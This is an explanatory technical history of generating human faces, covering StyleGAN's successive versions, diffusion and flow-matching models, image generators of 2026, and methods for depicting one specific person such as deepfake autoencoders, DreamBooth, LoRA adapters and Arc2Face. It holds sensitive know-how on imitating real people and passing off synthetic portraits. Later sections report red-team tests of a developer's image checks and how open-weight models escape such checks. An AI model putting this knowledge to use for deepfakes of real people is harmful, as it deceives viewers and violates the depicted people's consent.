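Karras and colleagues tested this with 40 attributes, such as whether a face is male or female. They measured how well a flat boundary in latent space separated faces with an attribute from faces without it. Lower scores mean better separation. The conventional generator scored 10.78 in z, and the finished StyleGAN scored 3.79 in w.

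The second component, the synthesis network, makes the picture. It begins with the same grid of 4 × 4 positions for every face, whose values it learned in training, and passes it through 18 layers, two for each resolution from 4 × 4 to 1,024 × 1,024. At each layer, w sets a "style", which consists of a scale y_s and an offset y_b for every feature map. (A feature map is a grid of numbers that records where in the image some pattern occurs.) The network normalises each map and then applies the style:

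new value = y_s × (old value − mean of the map) / (standard deviation of the map) + y_b

If a map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 14 lies two standard deviations above the mean. A style with a scale of 3 and an offset of 1 changes that value to 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. The style applies to the whole map, so it can strengthen or weaken a pattern everywhere but can't place it at one spot. The next layer normalises again, which removes the previous scale and offset and so confines each style's effect to one layer.

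### Style mixing and noise

Separate styles make it possible to build a face from two latent vectors. In style mixing, the program computes w₁ and w₂, uses w₁ for the layers up to some crossover point and w₂ for the rest. Karras and colleagues copied styles from one generated face into another and recorded what the second face inherited:

| Layers that receive the copied styles | What the second face inherits |
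|---|---|
| 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 | Pose, face shape, general hairstyle, glasses |
| 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 | Smaller facial features, details of hairstyle, open or closed eyes |
| 64 × 64 to 1,024 × 1,024 | Mainly the colour scheme and fine texture |

They also mixed styles during training, for 90% of the pictures in the final version, so that the network could not rely on neighbouring layers having matching styles. FID barely changed for ordinary faces, from 4.42 to 4.40, but fell from 8.22 to 5.11 for faces mixed from two vectors.

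Some details of a portrait are arbitrary, such as the exact position of each hair, freckle or pore. Earlier generators had to derive this apparent randomness from the latent vector, which used up capacity and often left repeated patterns in the picture. StyleGAN instead adds a fresh grid of random noise after each convolution, with a learned strength for each feature map. When Karras and colleagues kept the styles fixed and changed the noise 100 times, the variation appeared mainly in the hair, outlines and parts of the background, and also in the reflections in the eyes. Without noise, the pictures looked smooth and painted. Noise in the coarse layers produced large curls, while noise in the fine layers produced small curls and skin pores.

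Most of the fall in FID from 8.04 to 4.40 came from longer training, a different loss and other adjustments to the old design, which lowered it to 5.25. The new features (the mapping network, styles, noise and mixing) together account for the remaining 0.85. StyleGAN's greater contribution was control over the picture, which FID does not measure.

### The truncation trick

Rare kinds of faces have few training examples, and the generator draws them badly. The truncation trick avoids them by pulling each w towards the average vector w̄:

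w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and with ψ = 0 every latent vector gives the same average face. At ψ = 0.7, the value Karras and colleagues used for their sample pictures, an entry that lies 1.0 above the average moves to 0.7 above it, and the variance of every entry falls to 0.7² = 49% of its original value. Karras and colleagues applied this scaling only to the styles from 4 × 4 to 32 × 32, which keeps shapes near the average but leaves the full range of colour and fine texture.

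Truncation makes unusual face shapes and poses rarer, along with accessories that the generator often gets wrong. As the later StyleGAN2 paper points out, truncation can trade variety for quality, but no setting restores variety that the generator never learned. Karras and colleagues computed all their FID values without truncation, so the published scores reflect the generator's full output, including its failures. The pictures that made StyleGAN famous, however, came from the region around the average, where failures are less common.

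### Which defects the later versions removed

Many StyleGAN portraits contained a blob that looked like a drop of water. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found the blob in the feature maps from 64 × 64 resolution upwards, even when it was invisible in the final picture. They attributed it to the normalisation step, which divides each map by its own standard deviation and so erases information about the maps' relative strengths. A small, extremely bright spot dominates the standard deviation, so the network can change the spot's size to control the strength of everything else in the map. When they removed the normalisation, the blobs disappeared.

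StyleGAN2 keeps the control over styles but rescales the convolution's weights instead of the map. The style first multiplies the weights, and the network then divides them by the square root of the sum of their squares. If the scaled weights are 3 and 4, the network divides both by 5 to get 0.6 and 0.8. This gives the output the right strength on average without using the map's actual values, so a bright spot no longer affects the scaling.

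The second defect appeared when a generated head turned. Its teeth stayed aligned with the camera instead of following the jaw, then jumped to a new position. Karras and colleagues attributed this to progressive growing, in which each resolution served for a while as the final output. This pushed its layers to produce as much fine detail as possible at preferred positions. StyleGAN2 instead trains all layers from the start and adds up contributions from every resolution. It still focuses on coarse structure early in training, without being forced to. The same analysis showed that the megapixel portraits were closer to sharpened 512 × 512 images, so the researchers doubled the number of feature maps in the higher-resolution layers.

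These changes cut FID from 4.40 to 2.84, but the score did not fall most for the changes a viewer would notice most. Removing the blobs, a flaw in nearly every picture, changed it by only 0.01. Dropping progressive growing and changing the architecture lowered it from 4.34 to 3.31, and using larger networks lowered it to 2.84.

StyleGAN3 addressed a flaw in StyleGAN2 that is visible only in motion. In a StyleGAN2 animation, strands of hair and other fine details stay at fixed pixel positions while the face moves. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) traced this "texture sticking" to aliasing, the false patterns that arise when a grid of samples is too coarse for the signal. If a network enlarges a grid from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 by repeating each value, the original squares remain visible. Later layers can use these traces to determine positions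 in the image, and can then tie details to those positions instead of to the face.

To fix this, Karras and colleagues treated each feature map as samples of a continuous image and filtered out any detail too fine for its grid. They replaced the fixed starting grid with a set of waves that the program can shift by a fraction of a pixel. They also removed the noise inputs, one of the original StyleGAN's main features, because the noise is tied to pixel positions and doesn't move with the head. To test the result, they shifted the generator's internal input and measured how closely the whole picture shifted with it. On FFHQ, this score rose from 13.58 to 61.21 decibels, which means the mean squared error fell by a factor of nearly 60,000.

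| Generator | Visible defect it removed | FFHQ FID |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN (2017) | Low resolution | 8.04, as measured in the StyleGAN paper |
| StyleGAN (2018) | Repeated patterns in hair and other random detail | 4.40 |
| StyleGAN2 (2019) | Water-drop blobs, and teeth that jump as the head turns | 2.84 |
| StyleGAN3-T (2021), for shifts | Detail that sticks to the screen | 2.79 |
| StyleGAN3-R (2021), for shifts and rotations | Detail that sticks to the screen | 3.07 |

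The StyleGAN3 figures do not show progress on still portraits, because the modified StyleGAN2 in the same experiments scored better, at 2.70. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, presents StyleGAN3 as an improvement in FID, which is true for an unaligned version of FFHQ, where its two variants scored 3.67 and 3.66 against StyleGAN2's 3.79, but not for the standard set. Karras and colleagues noted that teeth still moved incorrectly when a head turned. They suspected that the discriminator, which they had not redesigned, favoured front teeth at certain pixel positions. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022), which compares several generators, reports bands in the skin of nearly every picture in StyleGAN3's own selection of samples. One portrait had a honeycomb-like pattern in its glasses and no eyelashes. Such marks are easiest to find when someone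 enlarges the picture and knows what to look for.

### Inversion and editing

Inversion is the search for a latent vector, w, that reproduces a given picture. The program generates a face from w, measures how much it differs from the target, uses the gradient to adjust w, and repeats. Blanz and Vetter had earlier fitted their 3D head to a photograph by a similar search. To measure the difference, researchers usually compare features from a recognition network, weighted to match human judgements of similarity, because comparing raw pixels would penalise a hair that has moved slightly.

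Karras and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 could reconstruct its own pictures almost perfectly, but its reconstructions of real photographs, even ones from the training set, clearly differed from the originals. That difference helps to attribute a picture to the network that made it, but it makes portraits harder to edit because the person may no longer look like themselves. A common workaround is to search for a separate w for each of the 18 layers, which raises the number of adjustable values from 512 to 9,216. This improves the match, but it can also fit pictures that the generator could never have produced from a single w, so a close match does not prove that the face can be edited well.

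Once a picture has a latent vector, an edit is an addition:

w′ = w + t·n

where n is a direction of length 1 for some trait and t is the strength of the change. To find such directions, researchers can use the procedure that Karras and colleagues devised to test StyleGAN's latent space. They generated 200,000 faces, had a classifier label each for a trait, kept the half with the most confident labels and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups. The direction at right angles to the boundary is n.

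Suppose w has two entries instead of 512, and let n = (0.6, 0.8) be the direction for glasses, with the boundary at n · w = 0. The face with w = (1, −2) has n · w = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so it is on the side without glasses. Adding 2n to w gives (2.2, −0.4), for which n · w = 1.32 − 0.32 = 1, so the new face has glasses.

The boundary reflects whatever the labelled faces have in common. If the faces with glasses tend to be older, the edit may also add wrinkles. A user who has a direction m for age can subtract the part of the edit direction n that lies along m, which leaves n − (n · m)m. Age may still change, because the picture doesn't depend linearly on w.

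### This Person Does Not Exist

Nvidia released StyleGAN's code in February 2019. Phillip Wang, a software engineer at Uber, used it for thispersondoesnotexist.com, which showed a single generated face and replaced it with a new one whenever the visitor reloaded the page. He announced the site on 11 February in a Facebook group about artificial intelligence. Visitors could get a new face with one click and save the picture, without the suitable graphics processor and programming that this had previously required.

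Other sites followed, including Which Face Is Real?, which two academics at the University of Washington set up to make the public aware of the technology. It asked visitors to choose between a photograph and a StyleGAN portrait. In September 2019 a company published 100,000 generated portraits as stock photographs. By December, Facebook had removed a network of accounts that used generated profile pictures. A new face had an advantage over a stolen photograph for deceptive accounts because a reverse image search could not find an earlier copy online. But because the FFHQ photographs were aligned before training, the eyes in StyleGAN portraits appear in nearly the same place every time, and a row of such profile pictures can look suspiciously uniform.

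### Where GANs remain in use

Diffusion models displaced GANs as the leading image generators in the early 2020s, and StyleGAN is now mostly of historical interest as a way to make new pictures. Its remaining advantages are that it is fast, needing only one pass through the network, and has a compact latent space that suits editing. In 2025 and 2026, researchers still used GANs to edit and restore portraits and to produce faces in bulk for experiments. Adversarial training also continued inside other systems. Many diffusion models work on compressed pictures, and developers commonly train the compressing network with a discriminator to keep its output sharp. Some methods for reducing a diffusion model's many steps to a few also use a discriminator.

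Psychologists still often use faces from the StyleGAN series, which supplies the images for most studies of whether people can recognise synthetic faces. StyleGAN can generate any number of invented people in the same format as the real photographs in FFHQ, so the real and synthetic images are well matched. However, the studies' results apply most directly to centred head-and-shoulders portraits from generators built between 2018 and 2021.

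## How do diffusion models and today's image generators produce a face?

A GAN computes a face in one pass through its generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, so its network only has to learn to estimate the noise in a picture. The idea dates from 2015, but *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that it could produce high-quality images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, their model had an FID of 3.17, slightly better than the 3.26 of a StyleGAN2 variant. They also trained a model on celebrity portraits of 256 × 256 pixels.

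### Adding noise to a photograph

Ho and colleagues scaled pixel values to lie between −1 and 1 and defined 1,000 steps, each of which shrinks the values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. The variance of the added noise, β_t, rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. If α_t = 1 − β_t and ᾱ_t is the product of α₁ to α_t, one formula gives the picture after any number of steps:

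x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the photograph and ε is a grid of random numbers from a standard Gaussian. By the last step ᾱ_t has fallen to about 0.00004, which leaves the photograph at 0.6% of its original strength.

Take a pixel on a brightly lit cheek with x₀ = 0.6, which is 204 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Around step 370, ᾱ_t = 0.25. If the random number for this pixel is ε = −0.4, then

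x_t = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.866 × (−0.4) = 0.300 − 0.346 = −0.046,

which is a mid-grey of about 122. Anyone who knows the noise can undo the damage exactly:

x₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t = (−0.046 + 0.346) / 0.5 = 0.6.

A program that is generating a new face has no record of the noise, because there never was a photograph. It needs a network that can estimate ε from x_t alone, and training supplies one:

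1. Pick a photograph x₀, a step t and some noise ε at random.
2. Compute x_t with the formula.
3. Give x_t and t to the network ε_θ, which outputs a noise estimate for every pixel.
4. Change the network's parameters θ slightly to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

If the network outputs −0.3 for the example pixel, its squared error is 0.01, and the implied value of x₀ is 0.43 instead of 0.6. The program always has the right answer to compare with, so it needs no discriminator. This kind of training also avoids the mode collapse and instability of GANs, as Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*.

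### From noise to a face

To generate a picture, the program fills a grid with Gaussian noise, calls it x_T, with T = 1,000, and works backwards. At each step it computes

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z

where z is fresh noise, which the program leaves out at the very last step, and σ_t² can simply equal β_t. For the example pixel β_t is about 0.0074. Even with a perfect noise estimate, the first term moves the pixel only from −0.046 to −0.043, while the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.086. A single step therefore achieves almost nothing that a viewer could see.

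The program could instead use the noise estimate to jump straight to x₀, but the result would be blurry. As with the autoencoder, training with squared error pushes the network toward the average of all the photographs that could have produced the input, and almost any face could have produced an input that is nearly pure noise. Small steps avoid settling on this average because after each one the network makes a new estimate from a slightly cleaner picture, which is compatible with fewer faces, until the remaining candidates differ only in detail.

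Ho and colleagues observed this order, with large features appearing first and details last. They stopped the process partway through a celebrity portrait and finished it several times with different random noise. Stopping late produced faces that differed only in fine detail, while stopping early produced faces that shared only large-scale features. They also added 500 steps of noise to two real portraits, blended the noisy versions and removed the noise. Pose, skin tone, hairstyle and expression varied smoothly as they changed the blend, but eyewear did not.

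The drawback of diffusion models was the amount of computing they required. Rombach and colleagues cite an earlier model that took about five days to produce 50,000 pictures on one high-end graphics processor, or nearly nine seconds a picture. Training the most powerful models took 150 to 1,000 processor-days.

### Latent diffusion

Much of that computation went into details too fine for people to see. Ho and colleagues had calculated that such details took up more than half of the information in their model's encoding of an image. Rombach and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder to compress each picture into a small grid of codes, then ran the diffusion process on the codes. A decoder turns the finished codes back into pixels in one pass. They trained the autoencoder so that its reconstructions matched the original photographs in the features a recognition network extracts,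 and added a discriminator that examines small patches of the image.

Compressing by a factor of 8 in each direction reduces 256 × 256 pixels to 32 × 32 positions, a sixty-fourth as many. In tests on ImageNet with equal training steps, a model with this compression reached an FID 38 points lower than one that worked on pixels. Factors of 1 and 2 made training slow, and a factor of 32 discarded too much of the picture. Any compression loses some detail, which matters most for small faces. A face 64 pixels wide in a crowd spans only 8 positions, from which the decoder must reconstruct two eyes and a mouth.

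On standard portraits, diffusion did not beat the best GANs. At 256 × 256 pixels on FFHQ, the latent diffusion model had an FID of 4.98, worse than StyleGAN's 4.16 and a later GAN's 3.08. It covered slightly more of the variety in the photographs, with a recall of 0.50 against 0.46 for both GANs. Stein and colleagues later found that FID also tends to underrate diffusion models compared with human judges. The more important advantage of diffusion models was that they could learn from pictures of almost anything and take instructions in words, whereas GANs had worked best on collections with limited variety, such as aligned faces.

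### How a prompt steers the picture

Rombach and colleagues trained a model with 1.45 billion parameters on captioned pictures from the web. A text encoder turns each word or part of a word in the caption into a vector, and the noise-estimating network consults these vectors through a mechanism called cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Each position in the image supplies a query (a row of Q), and each word supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V). The network multiplies a query by every key to get a score for each word, and divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, to keep the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a position near the chin scores 2 for "beard" and 0 for "hat", the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the value for "beard" has much more influence on that position.

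A model conditioned in this way may still follow the prompt only loosely. Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed, exaggerates the prompt's effect. During training, the program sometimes leaves out the caption, so that the same network learns to estimate noise with and without one. During generation it does both and combines the results:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅))

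Here c is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. Suppose the network's estimate for one value is 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it. With s = 1 the result is 0.14, so guidance has no effect. With s = 6 the result is 0.10 + 6 × 0.04 = 0.34, which is further in the prompt's direction than the network's own estimate of 0.14.

For text prompts, a guidance scale of only 1.5 reduced the FID of Rombach and colleagues' model from 23.31 to 12.63. In a related ImageNet test that used object classes instead of text prompts, guidance raised precision, the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, from 0.71 to 0.87, but lowered recall, a measure of variety, from 0.62 to 0.48. Guidance thus trades variety for quality, much like StyleGAN's truncation trick, and a high scale will tend to give more similar faces for the same prompt. Guidance remains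 in use. *HiUni* (2026), a study of a model that both interprets and generates images, used a scale of 6 and 100 steps for one of its main tests.

### Transformers and flow matching

Early diffusion models used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks a picture to a coarse grid and enlarges it again. Most newer ones use a transformer, the design behind language models. The transformer divides the compressed picture into pieces called tokens and updates each one using information from all the others, so it can match the left eye to the right even when they are far apart in the picture.

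The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba describes such a system in its *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). An existing model that handles both pictures and text reads the prompt, which can be up to about 1,000 tokens long. A diffusion transformer then processes the prompt's tokens and the image's tokens together. The autoencoder compresses by a factor of 16 in each direction instead of the usual 8, which turns a picture of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels into 128 × 128 positions. With one token per position, the transformer has a quarter as many image tokens to process and a sixteenth as many pairs of them to compare.

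Many of these transformers learn by flow matching, which replaces the noising schedule with a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

Now t runs from 0 for the photograph to 1 for pure noise. The network learns to predict the velocity ε − x₀, the rate at which each pixel's value changes as noise replaces the photograph. For the pixel with x₀ = 0.6 and ε = −0.4, the velocity is −1.0 and the value at t = 0.5 is 0.1. Stepping back to t = 0 gives 0.1 − 0.5 × (−1.0) = 0.6, the original value, so one step is enough if the predicted velocity is exactly right.

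In practice, the path from noise to picture curves, because the network again predicts an average over many possible photographs. It is still often straight enough to follow in a few dozen steps, and further training can reduce that number. Alibaba cut it from 40 to 4 for Qwen-Image-2.0, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Engineers usually count flow matching as a form of diffusion, since both methods turn noise into a picture in steps.

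### From random portraits to requested ones

StyleGAN, trained on FFHQ, produced centred portraits of random people, and a user could change them only through the latent vector. A user of a current generator can ask for a woman of about seventy at a bus stop at dusk, seen from the side, lit by a shop window and photographed with a cheap phone. The model can imitate the look of a phone photo without simulating the lens, because it has learned from captioned images which colours, blur and noise tend to accompany such descriptions.

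A prompt for a picture of a woman at a bus stop does not determine which woman appears, because different random noise at the start produces a different person. The model fills in whatever the user left out based on its training data, including any bias in who usually appears at bus stops. The eyes can now be anywhere in the frame, so people can no longer rely on the uniform eye alignment that exposed sets of StyleGAN profile pictures.

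Developers also no longer train generators only to match the distribution of photographs. Qwen-Image-2.0 trained first on small pictures and then on larger ones, up to 2,048 pixels wide, with filters that removed low-quality and unattractive images. The last stage rewarded outputs that scored well on models of human preference, including one specifically for portraits. A generator trained this way may produce faces that are better-looking than average. Ordinary faces can then be harder to get, though the user can ask for wrinkles or a bad haircut.

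### The generators of late 2026

The table draws mainly on *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of how generated images come to serve as evidence. The review compares developers' public documentation as it stood on 1 October. Hosted models run on the developer's computers, and open-weight models can be downloaded.

| Model | Developer | Access | Reference images | Other documented features |
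|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 | OpenAI | Hosted | Yes | Editing over several turns, drawings as a guide |
| Nano Banana family | Google | Hosted | Up to 14 (Pro) | 4K output and five consistent characters (Pro), cheaper 1K output (2 Lite) |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | xAI | Hosted | Yes | Local edits, batch processing |
| Seedream 5.0 family | ByteDance | Hosted | Photographs to edit | Edits to chosen regions, web search |
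| Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro | Alibaba | Hosted | 1 to 3 | Generation and editing in one model |
| Qwen-Image 2.1 | Alibaba | Open weights | Up to 10 | Local edits, transparent backgrounds |
| FLUX 3 | Black Forest Labs | Staged release, open-weight version planned | Up to 10 | Also generates video and sound |

All of them edit as well as generate. In a conversation, the user might ask for a portrait, then a darker coat, then a different expression, and each new picture takes the last one as input. Earlier systems tended to change things the user hadn't mentioned, and errors accumulated from turn to turn. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) reports progress on both problems and says the new model takes up to 50% less time per image than its predecessor. Users can now attach a comment to the part of the picture they want to change. People make more than 3 billion images a week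 with the company's image models.

Users can also edit an image by conversation, repairing a malformed ear or earring that might have revealed the picture as synthetic. Reference images can carry a real person's identity into new scenes. Wu and colleagues warn that pictures made from the same references will agree with each other, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scene took place.

Today's image generators can produce larger pictures than StyleGAN, whose output was about one megapixel. A square 4K picture, at 4,096 pixels a side, has sixteen times as many pixels as a StyleGAN picture. The previous version of OpenAI's model produced pictures up to 2K, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*. RunComfy, a company that resells access to image models, offers FLUX 3 pictures at 1K, 2K and 4K, and a 4K picture can take several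 minutes.

Price rarely limits how many images someone can generate. Black Forest Labs' *Welcome to the forest* lists the company's older models at $0.04 for a standard image and $0.06 for one of up to four megapixels, so a thousand standard portraits would cost $40. Google and ByteDance have since added cheaper tiers for bulk use.

The companies reveal much less about how their models work. Most current generators use diffusion, but OpenAI's announcement and safety documentation don't give the architecture of GPT Image 2.5. In 2025 the company described the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text. Public descriptions of the Nano Banana models and Grok Imagine Image 2.0 also focus on features. Black Forest Labs says in *FLUX 3* that a single flow-matching model learns from images, video and audio together,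 and promises more technical detail later. Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview* lists the model as a diffusion transformer with an undisclosed number of parameters.

Open models are catching up in convenience as well as quality. Qwen-Image 2.1 has 7 billion parameters and can make a picture in less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card (Martindale, 2026, *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*). The claim that it beats Nano Banana rests on Alibaba's own benchmarks. Another compact system, Swift-Image, can turn a single portrait into a chart of the same person with different hairstyles (*Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models*, 2026).

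### What a developer can prevent

A company that hosts its model sees every request and can intervene at several points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says the model's greater realism creates a new risk of more convincing deepfakes of real people, and describes checks against them. A language model first examines the request and can refuse it. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and inspects the finished image before the user sees it. The company can improve these checks after release, suspend accounts, and attach provenance records and watermarks to its images.

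OpenAI tested the checks with prompts written to produce forbidden images. With the more precise of its two new models, 1.09% of the prompts yielded a forbidden image that the checks missed, compared with 1.64% for the previous version. The difference was not statistically significant. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, where such prompts are far rarer. Across all categories, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture and the checks blocked 21.9%. For sexual prompts, only 10.4% led to a harmless picture and the checks blocked 89.1%, so protection in that category depended mostly on the checks around the model.

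A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out such checks, so the developer's remaining options mostly come before release. It can filter the training data, as Alibaba did for Qwen-Image-2.0 by removing sexual and otherwise inappropriate pictures at the first stage. Filtering makes unwanted output harder to obtain, but it can miss some pictures, and users can train a downloaded model further on their own material. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies if it later discovers a problem.

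Licences restrict what users are allowed to do without limiting the software's capabilities. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) calls the model open-source, although it comes under Qwen's research licence. That licence is unlikely to deter someone who intends to break the law with the model.

A company that hosts its model can take steps to prevent misuse, but it may not do so. In 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner found consent violations in sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, a hosted system. Some releases fall between hosted and open-weight. Black Forest Labs is first offering FLUX 3 through its own service and giving the weights privately to selected customers, with safety testing during each early-access phase. It plans to publish an open-weight version afterwards.

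## How can a model generate pictures of one particular person?

A written description can fit many people, so a generator needs information from photographs to show one particular person. Developers first trained a separate network for each pair of faces, then learned to adjust an existing generator to each new person. Later models take a face embedding or a photograph as input and need no extra training for each person.

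### One encoder and two decoders

Face swapping is older than deepfakes. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Blanz and others used the 3D morphable model to render one person's face with another person's pose and lighting. They copied the hair from the target picture, and a user had to mark facial landmarks and the hairline by hand.

The original deepfake network, which a Reddit user published in 2017, needed no 3D model. It consisted of two autoencoders that shared an encoder E. One decoder, D_s, drew only the source, the person whose face the user wanted to insert. The other, D_t, drew only the target, the person in the existing video. Training adjusted all three parts until

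D_s(E(x_s)) ≈ x_s and D_t(E(x_t)) ≈ x_t

for pictures x_s of the source and x_t of the target. To swap the faces, the program encoded a frame of the target and used the source's decoder:

swapped face = D_s(E(x_t)).

*MesoNet* (2018) describes an encoder that compressed each face from 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 values, to 1,024. The same 1,024 numbers had to describe both people, so they came to represent what the two sets of pictures had in common, such as pose, expression and lighting. Each decoder supplied the features of its own person. If the target smiled and looked left, D_s generated the source's face smiling and looking left, and the program blended it into the frame.

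This required hundreds or even thousands of photographs of both people, according to *Deepfake Detection using Biological Features* (2023), and several days of training on high-end graphics processors, according to *OGAN* (2020). Each new pair of people required a new training run.

Later face-swapping methods avoid this by using a face embedding. In one common design, a recognition network computes the source face's embedding, which sets the scale and offset of feature maps in the generator, much as w does in StyleGAN. A single trained network can then swap any two faces. Li and colleagues note that such methods transfer the inner face well but often get the face shape wrong.

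### Fine-tuning on a few photographs

Fine-tuning a text-to-image model can put a person into an entirely new scene, whereas a swap can only alter an existing picture. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned a finished model by continuing its training on three to five photographs of one subject. For a woman, every photograph would have the label "a [V] woman", where [V] stands for a rare string of characters with little prior meaning for the model. The prompt "a [V] woman on a beach" should then produce a picture of that woman on a beach.

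The ordinary noun lets the model use what it has already learned about women in general, such as how a head looks from an angle missing from the photographs. In a test with five subjects, a score for visual similarity to the subject was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with no noun.

With so few examples, the model may start to draw the same woman whenever a prompt mentions a woman. It may also repeat the poses in the photographs. Ruiz and colleagues therefore had the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of the general class, here "a woman", and added them to the training. Leaving out weights that depend on the noise level, the quantity to reduce is

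‖x̂(x_t, c) − x‖² + λ‖x̂(x′_t, c′) − x′‖².

Here x is a photograph of the subject, x_t is a noisy copy of it, c is the label with [V], and x̂ is the model's estimate of the clean picture. The symbols with a prime refer to a generated picture of the class and its ordinary label. The second term is the prior-preservation loss, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 1, a change to the network that lowers the first error by 0.05 but raises the second by 0.08 increases the total loss by 0.03, so training disfavors it.

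Adding the second term reduced the similarity between random members of the class and the subject from 0.664 to 0.493, which means the model had kept more of its general knowledge. The pictures of the subject also became slightly more varied, though their similarity to the subject fell from 0.712 to 0.684. Training took about five minutes on one data-centre processor. The 30 test subjects were objects and animals, so these scores do not measure the likeness of human faces.

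### Low-rank adapters

DreamBooth adjusts all the model's layers, so each new person requires another file as large as the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had already found a way around this problem for language models. They leave each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and train only a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, called the rank, is small. For example, suppose r = 1, B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (2, 0, 1). Their product BA has the rows (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0), so six trainable numbers determine nine changes.

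The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 1,048,576 weights, while a rank-8 correction has 8 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 16,384, or 1.6% as many. Hu and colleagues reduced the file for one adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB. They calculated that storing 100 such versions along with the shared original would take 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

An adapter for an image generator can store one person's appearance in a small file that anyone with the base model can use. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that people can make such an adapter from as few as 20 images in about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

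### From a face embedding to a portrait

Adapters still need a training run for each person. *Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas et al., 2024) instead trained one diffusion model on about a million people, so it could generate pictures of other people from their embeddings alone. ArcFace first reduces a photograph to an embedding of 512 numbers. The program pads the embedding with zeros to 768 entries and inserts it into a fixed sentence, "photo of a … person", where a descriptive word would go. A retrained text encoder processes the sentence, and the diffusion model uses the result through cross-attention, as it would an ordinary prompt. Since an embedding contains little about pose, expression or lighting, these vary with the random noise while the identity should stay the same.

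Training Arc2Face required several photographs of each person, which FFHQ does not offer. The researchers used 21 million small pictures from a face recognition dataset and enlarged them from 112 to 448 pixels a side with a restoration network. They tested the model on 500 invented faces from This Person Does Not Exist. The outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to the input face and only 0.37 to the closest training picture, so the model was not simply retrieving similar people from its training set.

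The score of 0.74 could be inflated because it comes from the same kind of network that supplied the input. But Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a different recognition network, and 50 human judges strongly preferred Arc2Face's likenesses to those of its closest competitor. Arc2Face can show only one person per picture and does not follow text prompts. Related models accept both an embedding and a prompt, but the two can conflict, for instance when a user supplies the embedding of a Chinese person and asks for a Viking.

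Arc2Face also shows that a face embedding is not anonymous. Anyone who obtained a suitable embedding from a database could generate a recognisable portrait of the person without ever seeing a photograph of them.

Arc2Face normally takes 25 denoising steps. *Identity-Conditioned Latent Consistency Distillation for Face Synthesis* (Chaves, Biesseck and Menotti, August 2026) describes a "student" network trained to do the same job in two or three. If a program adds no fresh noise between steps, each random starting grid leads along a fixed path to one picture. The student learned to produce the same output from neighbouring points on such a path, so it can jump most of the way to the end. Because each path ends at a single picture, the jump need not produce a blurred average of many faces.

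The time per image fell from 2.10 seconds to 0.48. At that rate, half a million images would take 67 processor-hours instead of 292, which matters to researchers who generate training data for face recognition. The change in FID depended on the reference pictures:

| Reference pictures | Arc2Face | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, celebrity photographs | 12.93 | 13.92 |
| WebFace42M, face recognition photographs | 9.80 | 9.32 |
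| AgeDB, photographs of people at different ages | 6.63 | 6.97 |
| Synth-500, invented faces | 5.67 | 8.70 |

Image quality thus stayed close to the original except on the invented faces. Chaves and colleagues did not measure how similar the input and output identities were, so it is unknown how much of the likeness remained.

### Reference images

Users of current image generators can attach a photograph and describe a new scene. The model's parameters stay the same, and it takes the person's appearance from the photograph with each request. A transformer can process tokens from the photograph together with those from the prompt and the unfinished picture, so it can use the eyes in the photograph when generating the new ones. Unlike a face embedding, the photograph also shows hair, clothes and build.

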